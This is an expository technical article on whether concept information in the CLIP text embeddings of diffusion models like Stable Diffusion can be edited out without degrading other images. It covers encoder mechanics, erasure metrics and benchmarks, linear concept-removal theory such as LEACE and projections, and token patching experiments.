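# Concept information in text encoder embeddings, and whether it can be edited without harming the image generator

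## How a prompt becomes vectors and how an edit is judged

A text-to-image model produces a picture from a written description, the prompt. Researchers have studied the internals of Stable Diffusion most often, partly because its developers published the weights, and much of the work on the subject uses versions 1.4 and 1.5. *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Kim and Qi, 2025) divides Stable Diffusion into three parts. A text encoder turns the prompt into a list of vectors. A diffusion model, the generator, starts from random noise and removes it step by step, with the vectors steering each step. A decoder then turns the result, a compressed array called a latent, into pixels.

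Such models learned from enormous collections of captioned web images, so they can imitate a living painter or produce nude pictures that nobody asked for. Concept erasure tries to stop a model from drawing one chosen concept. Most methods retrain the generator, but a smaller group leaves it unchanged and edits the vectors. This can work only if information about the concept can be located in the vectors, and it is useful only if that information can be removed without spoiling pictures of everything else.

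### From six words to a matrix

Take the prompt "a cat in Van Gogh style". Stable Diffusion 1.4 borrows its text encoder from CLIP, a pair of networks (one for images, one for text) that OpenAI trained on 400 million images with their captions. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, describe the text side. A tokenizer puts the prompt into lower case and cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a vocabulary of 49,152. It adds a start token in front and an end-of-text token behind. Six common words give six tokens, so the prompt now occupies eight positions. Stable Diffusion always works with 77, which *The CLIP Model is Secretly an Image-to-Prompt Converter* (2023) numbers from 0 to 76, and padding tokens fill the 69 that are left over. (Radford and colleagues give the maximum length as 76; the released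 model has 77 positions.)

Every token has a fixed vector in a lookup table, its input embedding, which is the same in every prompt. In Stable Diffusion 1.4 it is 768 numbers long. The encoder adds a second vector that marks the position, as *TuneVLSeg* (2024) sets out in its account of CLIP, and stacks the results into a matrix $W_0$ with 77 rows and 768 columns. Twelve layers then rewrite the matrix one after another:

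$$W_{i+1} = \mathcal{L}_{i+1}(W_i), \qquad i = 0, \dots, 11$$

The last matrix, after a final rescaling, is the prompt embedding. It has 59,136 entries, and each row is a token embedding. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, the generator receives no other information about the prompt, so an edit to this matrix can in principle control everything the prompt contributes to the picture.

At the start the rows are independent of one another. Each layer has two parts, self-attention and a small feed-forward network, and the feed-forward network treats every position separately. Only self-attention moves information between positions. From each row $i$ it computes a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. It scores every pair of positions by how well the query of one matches the key of the other, and turns the scores into weights that add up to one. Leaving out some bookkeeping:

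$$a_{ij} = \operatorname{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}\right), \qquad \text{row}_i \leftarrow \text{row}_i + \sum_j a_{ij}\, v_j$$

Here $d$ is the length of a key. After twelve rounds of this, the row for "style" can contain a good deal of information about which style the prompt names.

CLIP uses a causal mask that sets $a_{ij}$ to zero whenever position $j$ is to the right of position $i$, so each token embedding draws only on its own token and those before it. Radford and colleagues used the mask to keep open the option of starting from a pre-trained language model or adding a language-modelling task, but left both for later work. The mask strongly affects which token embeddings can contain information about a concept.

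| Position | Token | Text that can influence its embedding |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | start token | none |
| 1 | a | "a" |
| 2 | cat | "a cat" |
| 3 | in | "a cat in" |
| 4 | van | "a cat in van" |
| 5 | gogh | "a cat in van gogh" |
| 6 | style | the whole prompt |
| 7 | end-of-text token | the whole prompt |
| 8–76 | padding tokens | the whole prompt |

The embedding at "cat" cannot hold anything about the painter. At "van", the encoder cannot yet distinguish the painter from the vehicle, since the tokenizer has dropped the capital letter, and "a cat in van" suggests the vehicle, if anything. The name is complete only at "gogh", and every later position can hold it, including the padding, because CLIP's encoder lacks a mask that would exclude padding tokens from attention. Yu, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering the Text Embedding in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, attribute the prompt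 content in padding embeddings to this missing mask. Editing only the two rows for the artist's name therefore leaves 71 later rows in which the style may survive. With a different word order, such as "Van Gogh style cat", the row for "cat" can also hold the style.

CLIP was trained to match each image with its own caption among the 32,768 in a batch, by raising the cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between two vectors) for true pairs and lowering it for false ones. The comparison uses only one row from the text encoder, the end-of-text embedding, after a linear projection. The training objective therefore never specified what the final row for "cat" should contain. The padding rows come after the end-of-text token and could not affect the objective at all. The generator learned to use these rows later, in its own training, and CLIP's design does not show how it uses them.

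Several newer image models use T5, a language model from Google, alongside CLIP. T5's encoder has no causal mask, so the embedding at each position draws on the whole prompt, including the words after it. The embedding at "cat" can carry information about the style, and the one at "Van" can carry information about "Gogh". Findings about which CLIP tokens carry a concept may therefore not apply to T5.

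### From the matrix to a picture

The generator in Stable Diffusion 1.4 is a U-Net, a network that shrinks the latent through several resolutions and enlarges it again, and at every denoising step predicts the noise to remove. The prompt enters through cross-attention. This works like self-attention, except that the queries come from the image while the keys and values come from the text. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021), the paper behind Stable Diffusion, writes it as

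$$Q = W_Q\,\varphi(z_t), \qquad K = W_K\,\tau(y), \qquad V = W_V\,\tau(y)$$

where $\varphi(z_t)$ stands for the image features at step $t$ and $\tau(y)$ for the prompt embedding. Each location in the half-finished picture compares its query with the 77 keys and takes in a weighted mix of the 77 values. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), a textbook, places these layers at three resolution levels, so the text acts on coarse layout as well as on finer detail. Every cross-attention layer has its own $W_K$ and $W_V$, which means that one and the same token embedding yields different keys and values in different parts of the U-Net.

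At each step the model in fact makes two predictions, one with the prompt embedding $c$ and one with the embedding of an empty prompt, $\varnothing$. It then exaggerates the difference. Kim and Qi give the rule, known as classifier-free guidance, as

$$\tilde{\Phi}(z_t, c) = \Phi(z_t, \varnothing) + \alpha\,\bigl(\Phi(z_t, c) - \Phi(z_t, \varnothing)\bigr), \qquad \alpha > 1$$

A modest change to $c$ can have a large effect on the picture because $\alpha$ multiplies it. Changing the encoder's weights may also change the embedding of the empty prompt, which the model uses in every picture it makes.

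Newer models such as Stable Diffusion 3 and Flux replace the U-Net with a transformer. Lee, Kim and Hwang (2026), in *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection*, note that these models lack explicit cross-attention and use T5 together with CLIP. Flux uses joint attention, although Xie, Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Erasing Concepts, Steering Generations*, at one point mistakenly call it "attention-free". In joint attention, text vectors and image patches form one sequence, and each can draw on the other. The text vectors therefore keep changing inside the generator, and an edit to the prompt embedding sets only their starting values.

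Some models, though not Stable Diffusion 1.4, also take a pooled vector, a single vector for the whole prompt that the encoder derives from its end-of-text embedding. *SDXL* (Podell, English and colleagues, 2023) describes a larger model with a second text encoder, which widens the matrix from 768 to 2,048 columns and also supplies the pooled vector. If an edit removes a concept from SDXL's matrix but not from its pooled vector, the concept can still reach the image generator.

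### Where to edit, and what to ask

A developer can intervene in three places. The first is the prompt embedding, which can be edited after the encoder has finished and before the generator starts. This leaves all weights unchanged, and the edit can differ from prompt to prompt. The second is the encoder's weights. Changing them makes the encoder return a different matrix for "Van Gogh" from then on. The third is the generator's weights, which can be changed so that the same matrix no longer leads to a Van Gogh. Retraining the generator is the most common approach, but it reveals little about what the vectors hold, since a retrained generator can stop using information that is still there. The line between editing the text vectors and editing the generator is not always clear. Unified Concept Editing (UCE), for example, alters $W_K$ and $W_V$, which belong to the generator but act directly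 on the text vectors.

Each choice has practical drawbacks. Kim and Qi point out that an edited CLIP encoder can be reused in any generator that still depends on CLIP, though the methods that fine-tune it on pairs of safe and unsafe examples need a large and carefully made dataset. Edits at the moment of use need no new weights. If a model's weights are public, a user can undo either kind of edit by deleting the extra step or restoring the original CLIP encoder. Xie and colleagues rate the places of intervention in words, but measurements are a better guide because these ratings are inconsistent. They rate adversarial training of the text encoder as highly effective in one table and moderately effective in another.

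An evaluation should settle two separate questions: whether the embedding contains information about a concept in some token, layer or direction, and whether that information can be changed without affecting anything else. Xie and colleagues write that the field assumes concepts are at least partly separable inside the model, and they list the failure of that assumption among the main open problems. For example, a crude attempt to erase "English Springer Spaniel" may suppress dogs in general. The breed could be easy to identify from an embedding and still be encoded along directions that all dogs share. Failure to erase a concept does not prove that the edited part of the embedding lacked the information, because other rows may contain copies.

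### Measuring erasure

Erasure is usually measured by the attack success rate, the share of test prompts written to elicit an erased concept that still produce it. To identify nudity, researchers use a detector. Lee and colleagues run NudeNet, a network that detects exposed body parts, and count an image as nude when NudeNet's score exceeds 0.45. Other researchers report how many body parts NudeNet detects over a fixed set of prompts. For objects and styles, researchers use an image classifier. Both surveys define a separate "erasure success rate" as the share of images in which the classifier still detects the concept, so lower is better despite the name.

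The choice of prompts matters as much as the detector. I2P, a standard set, has 4,703 prompts written by real users, and most of them do not lead to nudity even in an unedited model. Lee and colleagues measured nudity rates of 17.80% for the original Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 4.49% for the original Flux1.dev. A rate of 4% after editing would therefore be a clear improvement for Stable Diffusion 1.4 but almost none for Flux1.dev. Adversarial prompts produce nudity much more often. With Ring-A-Bell, an attack that searches the space of text embeddings for wordings that bring an erased concept back, the unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced nudity in up to 95.79% of cases.

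Ring-A-Bell works without access to the diffusion model. UnlearnDiffAtk has that access and searches for new prompts against each edited model, which makes it the more demanding test. A fixed list of prompts is written before the edit, so an edited encoder may block the concept for those prompts while other wordings can still produce it.

Detectors also make mistakes. Lee and colleagues checked NudeNet by having a multimodal language model judge the images, and the model gave different ratings to two methods that NudeNet had rated about equally. No nudity detector can tell a clothed person from grey noise, so both count as successful edits.

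### Measuring preservation

To check what else an edit has changed, researchers mostly have the edited model generate images from the captions in COCO, a collection of captioned everyday photographs. The CLIP score is the average cosine similarity between CLIP's embeddings of each image and its caption. Scores vary within a narrow range in practice. In one test by Lee and colleagues, the intact model scored 0.310, and after an encoder edit badly degraded its images, a model still scored 0.187, so a drop of 0.02 is worth noticing. The score also inherits CLIP's weaknesses. If CLIP fails to make a distinction, the score can't reflect it, and the encoder under test probably represents it unreliably too.

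FID, the Fréchet Inception Distance, compares two sets of images. An image-recognition network turns every image into a list of features, and each set then has a mean $\mu$ and a covariance $\Sigma$:

$$\text{FID} = \lVert \mu_1 - \mu_2 \rVert^2 + \operatorname{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma_1 + \Sigma_2 - 2(\Sigma_1 \Sigma_2)^{1/2}\right)$$

FID can be computed against real photographs or against the unedited model's images, and it means something different in each case. Values from different papers are not comparable. For example, UCE has an FID of 9.77 in Lee and colleagues' COCO test after nudity is erased, and 182.01 in a benchmark on styles and objects. FID also does not measure whether images match their prompts, so it would hardly change if an edited model drew a dog for every cat caption and a cat for every dog caption.

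LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) compares pairs of images. Researchers generate one image before the edit and one after, using the same caption and starting noise, and a neural network measures how different the two look. A score of zero means they are identical. LPIPS detects small changes that the averages miss, but harmless changes also raise the score, such as a cat turning its head.

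COCO captions also rarely mention painters, so an edit that removed other Impressionists along with Van Gogh could pass all three tests. Kim and Qi give this example when they call the effects on non-target concepts under-studied.

### UnlearnCanvas

Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2024) built the *UnlearnCanvas* benchmark to address this gap. They collected 20 photographs for each of 20 kinds of object and used an online photo editor to render every photograph in 60 styles, producing 24,000 stylised images. Each has a caption of the form "An image of [object] in [style] style." They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the collection and trained a classifier to recognise the styles and objects. They used artificial styles because these are easier to classify reliably. With real artworks, a classifier named the right style for only 56.7% of the images from a fine-tuned model, compared with 98% in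 UnlearnCanvas.

The test then erases one style or object, generates pictures for all the prompts and labels them with the classifier. If the target is the Van Gogh style, unlearning accuracy is the share of pictures from Van Gogh prompts that the classifier does not label as Van Gogh. In-domain retention accuracy is the share of pictures in the other 59 styles that still have the right style, and cross-domain retention accuracy is the share of pictures that still show the right object. When the target is an object, styles and objects swap roles. Zhang and colleagues also tried narrower targets, such as dogs in Van Gogh style, where the model should still draw cats in that style and dogs in every other style.

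Unlearning accuracy is easy to inflate. With 60 styles, random labels would miss the target style, and so count as successful unlearning, about 98% of the time. A similar effect inflated the scores of ESD, a widely used method that retrains the generator. After ESD erased an object, its images often showed nothing identifiable, and the classifier labeled them "Sea" or "Trees". When the target was "Sea", these images looked like waves, so ESD scored poorly. The standard prompts are also plain. Under adversarial prompts, unlearning accuracy fell below 60% for all nine methods in the benchmark.

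The retention accuracies are averages, so with 59 other styles, completely losing one close neighbour lowers the average by less than two percentage points. Zhang and colleagues' heat maps are more informative because they give a value for each concept. The benchmark's styles are also more uniform than any painter's work, since one piece of software applied each style in the same way to every photograph. A good score shows that an edit can separate 60 such categories in a model that the benchmark's makers fine-tuned on them. Real artists' styles are likely to be harder to separate because they overlap and change over a career.

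## The argument that editing the encoder alone can work

Editing the vectors doesn't remove any of the generator's capabilities. If Stable Diffusion could imitate Van Gogh's brushwork before the edit, the weights that produce the brushwork are still there afterwards. The argument for editing the vectors anyway depends on how a prompt reaches those weights.

### The argument in steps

The prompt reaches the generator only as vectors. If a model paints in Van Gogh's style because the prompt names him, those vectors must differ from the ones it would receive for a prompt that doesn't. *LEACE* (Belrose et al., 2023), a paper on removing concepts from embeddings, makes the same point about neural networks in general. It uses the data-processing inequality, by which a network's output cannot contain more information about a concept than its input or its hidden states do.

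A prompt affects the generator only through the encoder's output, including any pooled vector, so two prompts with identical embeddings produce identical pictures when the noise is the same. Replacing the embedding of every Van Gogh prompt with that of an anchor prompt, such as "a painting of a cat", would therefore erase Van Gogh completely without changing the generator. This kind of erasure is always possible in principle, but it is hard to catch every prompt that should count and leave the others unchanged.

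We can be certain only that the vectors contain enough information to select the painter. The details of his brushwork may be stored in the generator's weights, and the embedding could work like a catalogue number that points to them. If so, editing the encoder would stop ordinary prompts from producing that number, but anyone who can feed vectors straight into the generator could still get images in his style.

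The rest of the argument depends on whether training places concepts along separate directions, which is an empirical question. A token embedding has 768 dimensions, enough room for many such directions, but that doesn't show that training produced them. If it did, an edit can change embeddings only along the Van Gogh direction, and the embedding of a bicycle prompt, which has no component along that direction, stays the same.

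### A bound on the risk of drawing the concept

Farashah, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *TEA*, put the erasure half of the argument into mathematics. TEA (Text Encoder Alignment) is a method that retrains only the encoder, so that prompts with the concept get embeddings like those of anchor prompts. The starting point is to write the model $M$ as an encoder $\tau$ followed by a generator $G$:

$$M = G \circ \tau$$

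Editing the encoder replaces $\tau$ with $\tau_\theta$ and gives a new model $M_\theta = G \circ \tau_\theta$. A detector $\phi_c$ returns 1 if a picture shows the concept $c$ and 0 if it doesn't. For prompts $p$ from some distribution $\mathcal{P}$, the concept risk is the probability that the picture shows the concept:

$$\mathcal{R}_{\mathcal{P}}(M_\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{p \sim \mathcal{P}}\,[\phi_c(M_\theta(p))]$$

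Let $\mathcal{P}_c$ be a distribution of prompts that elicit the concept in the original model, and let $\mathcal{P}_{\neg c}$ be a distribution of prompts that don't. Erasure succeeds if the risk on $\mathcal{P}_c$ is small.

Because $G$ never changes, each embedding $z$ has a fixed chance, averaged over the noise, of producing a picture with the concept. Farashah and colleagues call this chance $h^\star(z)$. Editing the encoder changes which embeddings the prompts map to, but not $h^\star$. If concept prompts map to the same embeddings as concept-free prompts, both must be equally likely to produce a picture with the concept.

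The $\mathcal{H}$-divergence measures how far the two groups of embeddings are from that. Take a class $\mathcal{H}$ of yes-or-no classifiers that operate on embeddings, and write $D_\theta^{c}$ and $D_\theta^{\neg c}$ for the distributions of embeddings that the edited encoder produces from the two kinds of prompt. Then

$$d_{\mathcal{H}}(D_\theta^{\neg c}, D_\theta^{c}) = 2 \sup_{\eta \in \mathcal{H}} \Bigl|\Pr_{z \sim D_\theta^{\neg c}}[\eta(z)=1] - \Pr_{z \sim D_\theta^{c}}[\eta(z)=1]\Bigr|$$

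The value is 0 if every classifier in the class returns "yes" equally often for both groups, and 2 if some classifier separates them perfectly. Proposition 1 of the paper states that

$$\mathcal{R}_{\mathcal{P}_c}(M_\theta) \;\le\; \mathcal{R}_{\mathcal{P}_{\neg c}}(M_\theta) + \tfrac{1}{2}\, d_{\mathcal{H}}(D_\theta^{\neg c}, D_\theta^{c})$$

Suppose the edited model generates nudity for 1% of concept-free prompts, and the best classifier in $\mathcal{H}$ returns "yes" 5 percentage points more often for one group of prompts than for the other. The divergence is then 0.1, and at most 6% of the pictures from concept prompts can show nudity.

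The proof requires that $\mathcal{H}$ contain, for every threshold $t$ from 0 up to 1, the classifier that returns "yes" when $h^\star(z) > t$. By the definition of the divergence, each classifier's "yes" rates in the two groups differ by at most $\frac{1}{2}d_{\mathcal{H}}$. The average of any quantity between 0 and 1 equals the integral, over $t$ from 0 to 1, of the probability that the quantity exceeds $t$. The average values of $h^\star$ in the two groups, which are the two concept risks, therefore also differ by at most $\frac{1}{2}d_{\mathcal{H}}$.

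The requirement on $\mathcal{H}$ is demanding because $h^\star$ contains the entire generator and the detector, so its thresholds may have very complicated shapes. Farashah and colleagues check their alignment with linear classifiers on embeddings averaged over a prompt's tokens, but a linear classifier can miss differences that would still affect the generator's output. If $\mathcal{H}$ includes every possible classifier, though, the bound is useless. As long as each prompt has its own embedding, some classifier could memorise which embeddings belong to which group, so the divergence would be 2 and the bound would only guarantee a risk of at most 100%. The tightest choice is the thresholds of $h^\star$ alone, but evaluating those means running the generator, in which case one may as well measure the risk directly. The bound is therefore better for explaining why alignment should work than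 for certifying that it has worked. It also concerns an average over $\mathcal{P}_c$, so it doesn't cover an attacker's prompts unless $\mathcal{P}_c$ includes prompts like them.

The bound also does not guarantee that the generator will still follow unrelated prompts. If an encoder returned the embedding of the empty prompt for every input, the two groups of embeddings would be identical, the divergence would be zero, and the concept risk would be as low as that of the empty prompt. This would count as excellent erasure under the bound, even though the generated images would no longer depend on what the user typed.

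Farashah and colleagues handle preservation separately, with a training term that keeps the embeddings of anchor prompts close to their original values. They also prove that the training has an equilibrium at which the embeddings of concept prompts and anchor prompts have the same distribution. But the proof assumes that some encoder can achieve this while keeping the anchors near their original positions, which is roughly what a sceptic would dispute. The assumption also concerns only anchors, which for nudity are mostly prompts for clothed women in similar scenes, so even the idealised result does not cover unrelated concepts such as cats or steam engines.

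### Projection in three dimensions

Whether the cats survive depends on geometry, and three dimensions are enough to show the problem. Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues (2026), in *MidSteer*, describe the usual recipe for removing a concept from a network's internal vectors. Average the vectors of examples with the concept, subtract the average of examples without it, and scale the result to length one. This is the concept direction $c$. Then subtract from each vector $h$ its component along $c$:

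$$h' = h - (h \cdot c)\,c$$

Suppose the concept direction is $c = (1, 0, 0)$ and a prompt has the embedding $(3, 1, 2)$. The embedding's component along $c$ is 3. The edit subtracts this component, which gives $(0, 1, 2)$ and leaves the other two coordinates unchanged.

The same edit turns a neighbouring concept at $(0.6, 0.8, 0)$, which could be another Post-Impressionist, into $(0, 0.8, 0)$. Its squared length falls from 1 to 0.64, a loss of 36%. A third concept at $(0, 0.8, 0.6)$ has no component along $c$, so the edit doesn't change it. In general, a unit vector loses a share of its squared length equal to the square of its cosine with $c$, so the loss is about 0.1% for a cosine of 0.03 and 81% for a cosine of 0.9. Overlap between directions causes leakage, which is greatest for the concepts most like the target.

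Could a cleverer edit spare the neighbour? Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections*, show that it can, at a price. They work with matrices that act on the text vectors, and they permit only changes that have no effect on a chosen list of preserved concepts. Everything on the list, and every weighted sum of its members, comes through exactly as before. Applied to the toy example, with the neighbour on the list and zero as the target's new value, their formula gives the map

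$$(x, y, z) \;\mapsto\; (0.75\,y,\; y,\; z)$$

This sends $c$ to zero and leaves $(0.6, 0.8, 0)$ unchanged. But $(0, 0.8, 0.6)$, which is not on the list and which plain projection did not change, becomes $(0.6, 0.8, 0.6)$, so it gains a component of the concept that the edit was meant to remove.

The list of preserved concepts can't grow forever either. In three dimensions, three independent preserved vectors span the whole space, so no change is possible. The same happens in 768 dimensions with 768 independent vectors. Zhang and colleagues allow for long lists by protecting only the dominant directions among the preserved concepts, so preservation becomes approximate rather than exact.

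They also prove a result about the milder approach of UCE, which fits new weights by least squares and adds a penalty for disturbing preserved concepts. With one target vector $c$, original weights $W_0$, a desired new output $v^*$, and a matrix $N$ that sums up the target and all the preserved vectors, the change in the weights works out as

$$\Delta W = (v^* - W_0 c)\; c^{\top} N^{-1}$$

Any other vector $u$ therefore moves along the same line as the target, by an amount proportional to $c^{\top} N^{-1} u$, which is its rescaled overlap with the target. If that overlap is at least a fraction $\lambda$ of the target's overlap with itself, the edit disturbs $u$ at least $\lambda$ times as much as it disturbs the target. A penalty can shrink the overlap, but if any remains, a stronger edit disturbs $u$ more.

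### Whether concepts have directions of their own

Whether editing the encoder alone can work depends largely on how the embedding represents concepts. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) distinguishes two properties. A concept is linearly separable if a flat boundary divides the embeddings that have it from those that don't. It has a concept direction if changing only that concept in an input always moves the embedding in the same direction, whatever else the input contains. Linear separability is common in modern models, but it doesn't guarantee a concept direction to use for editing.

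A small example makes the difference plain. Let the third coordinate record the subject, 1 for a cat and −1 for a house:

| Prompt | Embedding | After removing the first coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| cat | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 1) |
| cat in the style | (1, 1, 1) | (0, 1, 1) |
| house | (0, 0, −1) | (0, 0, −1) |
| house in the style | (1, −1, −1) | (0, −1, −1) |

The first coordinate perfectly separates styled prompts from plain ones, and the difference between the two groups' averages points along it. But the style moves cat prompts and house prompts differently, and after the projection the second coordinate still distinguishes every styled prompt from the plain ones. Farashah and colleagues found that a linear classifier could separate prompts with nudity from their anchors at every layer of the original CLIP encoder. This is evidence that the concept is linearly separable, but it doesn't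 show whether the concept has a single direction.

There is a theoretical reason to expect embeddings to represent different concepts in separate directions. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, study what embeddings must look like if linear classifiers trained on a few combinations of concepts are to work on all the others. For example, a classifier for "person" trained on pictures of cats sitting on people should also recognise a person sitting on a cat. They require that some embedding exist for every combination, that the classifiers transfer to unseen combinations, and that training on a different valid sample give the same predictions. Under standard training with two-valued concepts, these requirements imply that each embedding is a sum of one part per concept and that the directions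 of different concepts are perpendicular.

The proof assumes perfect generalisation, and CLIP often fails on unusual combinations. When Uselis and colleagues measured image embeddings from CLIP and similar models, they found the predicted structure only in part, and they did not study the token embeddings that a generator receives. The theory requires different concepts, such as colour and shape, to be perpendicular to each other. It doesn't require this of two values of the same concept, such as red and blue, and the measurements suggest that the values of one concept share only a few dimensions. If painters' styles are values of a single concept, Van Gogh and Monet may be crowded together in a small subspace, even if style as a whole separates cleanly from subject matter.

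Averages can hide this crowding. *Deciphering Personalization* (2025) reports a cosine of 0.03 between the vectors of different concepts in CLIP, which is about the average absolute cosine between two random directions in 768 dimensions. This is probably reassuring for unrelated concepts, but a single figure for the whole encoder doesn't show how close two painters are.

Some concepts overlap because of what they mean. *Decoder-as-a-Probe* (2026) cites earlier work in which concept directions form a hierarchy, so that the vector for "mammal" contains the vector for "animal". If the vector for "English Springer Spaniel" likewise contains the one for "dog", that would explain why crudely erasing the breed can suppress dogs in general. Using the difference between spaniel prompts and dog prompts as the concept direction might remove only what sets the breed apart. A prompt for a spaniel would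 then produce some other dog. The choice of anchor prompts, here the dog prompts, therefore partly determines what the edit removes.

Differences are also safer than raw embeddings because subtracting an anchor's embedding cancels what all prompts have in common. *Disentangling Hallucinations* (2026) describes CLIP's image and text embeddings as lying in separate regions that cover a restricted range of angles. Embeddings in such a region share a large common component, and projecting out the raw embedding of a Van Gogh prompt would remove much of it.

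### What linear removal guarantees

Belrose and colleagues worked out the theory of removing a concept as far as linear classifiers are concerned. They say that an embedding linearly guards a concept if no linear classifier can predict the concept from it better than a constant guess, under any convex measure of error. They prove that this holds exactly when the average embedding is the same for examples with the concept and examples without it. Equal averages are easy to arrange, and their method, LEACE (least-squares concept erasure), does so with the smallest possible average change to the embeddings:

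$$r(x) = x - W^{+} P\, W\,(x - \mu)$$

Here $\mu$ is the average of all embeddings. The matrix $W$ rescales the embeddings so they vary equally in every direction, $P$ projects onto the directions that correlate with the concept after rescaling, and $W^{+}$ undoes the rescaling.

In the toy example, suppose the data average zero, the concept shifts only the first coordinate, and across all prompts the first coordinate tends to be half the third. Plain projection turned $(3, 1, 2)$ into $(0, 1, 2)$. LEACE gives $(1, 1, 2)$, because it sets the first coordinate to the value predicted from the others. This result is closer to the original and more like an ordinary embedding. Gaintseva and colleagues prove that plain projection gives the same result as LEACE if the data have zero mean and vary equally and independently in every direction. CLIP's embeddings have a large common component, so they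 don't meet that condition until they are centred and rescaled.

Belrose and colleagues removed gender from the embeddings that BERT, a language model from Google, produced for short biographies. The accuracy of a classifier that predicts the person's profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%, so most of the other information survived. The gap between men and women in how often the classifier correctly identified their profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084. When the researchers fitted the classifier again on the edited embeddings, the gap rose to 0.158, so information related to gender was evidently still available to a classifier that could adapt to the edit.

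In the example of the cats and houses, styled and plain prompts have the same average embedding after the projection, $(0, 0, 0)$, so the edit fully meets the definition of linear guarding. A nonlinear rule can still identify the style with certainty by checking whether the second coordinate differs from zero. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no practical edit can hide a concept from every nonlinear method without destroying other information, unless one knows in detail how the data arose.

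He, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that linear erasure involves a trade-off when concepts tend to occur together. For example, if 90% of Van Gogh prompts and 10% of other prompts ask for an oil painting, a linear score that is 1 for oil paintings and 0 for everything else will average 0.9 for Van Gogh prompts and 0.1 for the rest. LEACE has to make those averages equal. One way is for the score to stop distinguishing oil paintings. Another is to lower the score of every Van Gogh prompt by 0.8, but then a Van Gogh oil scores 0.2 while other oils score 1, so the Van Goghs can still be identified among oil paintings. In tests on 85 pairs of facial attributes, this kind of information remained after LEACE in all four image encoders tested, including CLIP's. The numbers may differ for text encoders, but the proof applies to any embedding. It also favours fitting an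 edit on matched prompts that differ only in the target, since matching removes the association.

Even the linear guarantee is exact only for the data used to fit the edit. On new data, the squared difference remaining between the averages grows with the number of dimensions and shrinks with the number of examples, as He and colleagues show. With 768 dimensions and a few hundred prompts, this difference could be considerable.

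### Mixed context and a nonlinear generator

The geometry above treats a concept as a property of one vector, but self-attention copies information about the concept into the vectors of other tokens. Farashah and colleagues tested whether this matters by aligning only the tokens that name the concept. Attacks using one set of adversarial prompts then succeeded 28.3% of the time, compared with 1.2% when the researchers aligned every token except padding. However, the broader edit made images for ordinary captions slightly worse than the narrower one did.

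Context can also cause an edit to change concepts it was guaranteed to preserve. Zhang and colleagues' double projections should leave preserved objects exactly as they were, but in Stable Diffusion 1.4 they lowered the accuracy of those objects by 2.4 percentage points on average. Zhang and colleagues say this happens because they compute the protected list from one set of vectors, while the generator receives vectors that also depend on position and the surrounding words. In Flux, where they edited the input embeddings before any mixing, the drop was 0.6 points. The comparison is suggestive at best, since the two models differ in many other ways.

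The generator's response is the least predictable part. The maps to keys and values are linear, so removing a direction from a token embedding removes its contribution to both. The softmax, many further layers and amplification by guidance then affect the result. A neighbouring concept whose embedding loses 36% of its squared length could still produce the right picture, or it could fall below some threshold and disappear. A projected embedding may also lie far from any the generator was trained on. Moving a concept prompt's embedding towards that of a real anchor prompt at least gives the edit a target similar to the training inputs.

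A linear edit may still work even though the generator is nonlinear. An unmodified generator learned from intact embeddings and, unlike the refitted classifier in the BERT test, can't adapt to edited ones, so the edit only needs to remove the information the generator already uses. Belrose and colleagues have some evidence on this from language models, which are also deeply nonlinear. When they removed linear information about parts of speech at every layer of Meta's LLaMA 7B, its prediction error rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte. Removing the same number of random directions left the error at 0.69, so the model evidently relied on information that a linear edit could remove.

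The same experiment shows that damage caused by an erasure method can easily be mistaken for the effect of removing the concept. SAL (spectral attribute removal), an older linear method that ignores correlations between features, raised the error to 3.24. Both methods remove the linear information about parts of speech, so Belrose and colleagues attribute the additional error to damage to other information.

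## Which tokens hold a concept

To erase a concept, an edit to the prompt embedding must change every row from which the generator could still draw that concept. CLIP's causal mask limits which rows can hold the concept, but we can't tell from the mask which of those rows do hold it or which ones the generator uses. Several groups have investigated this by giving the generator only part of a prompt embedding and examining the resulting image.

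### Drawing from a few tokens at a time

Toker, Galil and colleagues (2025), in *Padding Tone*, used a method that researchers call patching. They encode a prompt as usual, which gives the token embeddings $h_1, \dots, h_N$. Separately they encode a sequence that consists of nothing but padding tokens, which gives "clean" embeddings $p_1, \dots, p_N$ with no trace of the prompt. Then they choose a set $S$ of positions to keep and build a mixture:

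$$\tilde{t}_i = \begin{cases} h_i & \text{if } i \in S \\ p_i & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The generator generates an image from the mixture. If $S$ contains only the position of "cat" and the image shows a cat, that one embedding was enough to produce it.

Rows of zeros would also remove the prompt, but the generator was not trained on them, so they could spoil a picture for reasons unrelated to the missing words. Clean padding at least comes from the same encoder. A mixture of one real embedding and dozens of clean ones is still an unusual input, so a picture that shows the concept is stronger evidence than one that doesn't. Patching examines only the encoder's output, so it can't show at which layer the information arrived.

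The method can test whether a token is sufficient or necessary for a concept. A token is sufficient if the generator draws the concept when clean padding replaces every other token, and necessary if the concept disappears when clean padding replaces that token alone. A token can be sufficient without being necessary, because other tokens may also carry the concept. Clearing some tokens therefore removes the concept only if the remaining tokens are not sufficient together.

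### One token can stand for a whole word

In *Follow the Flow*, Kaplan, Toker and colleagues (2025) applied patching to single words and names. They took 1,053 prompts of 4 to 20 words from two standard collections, DrawBench and PartiPrompts, and left out prompts with misspellings, rare words or text to be written in the picture. They divided the prompts into lexical items, which are words or phrases that express one concept. "Hot air balloon" is one item, while "broken mirror" is two. They kept only nouns, names and adjectives, which left 3,891 different items.

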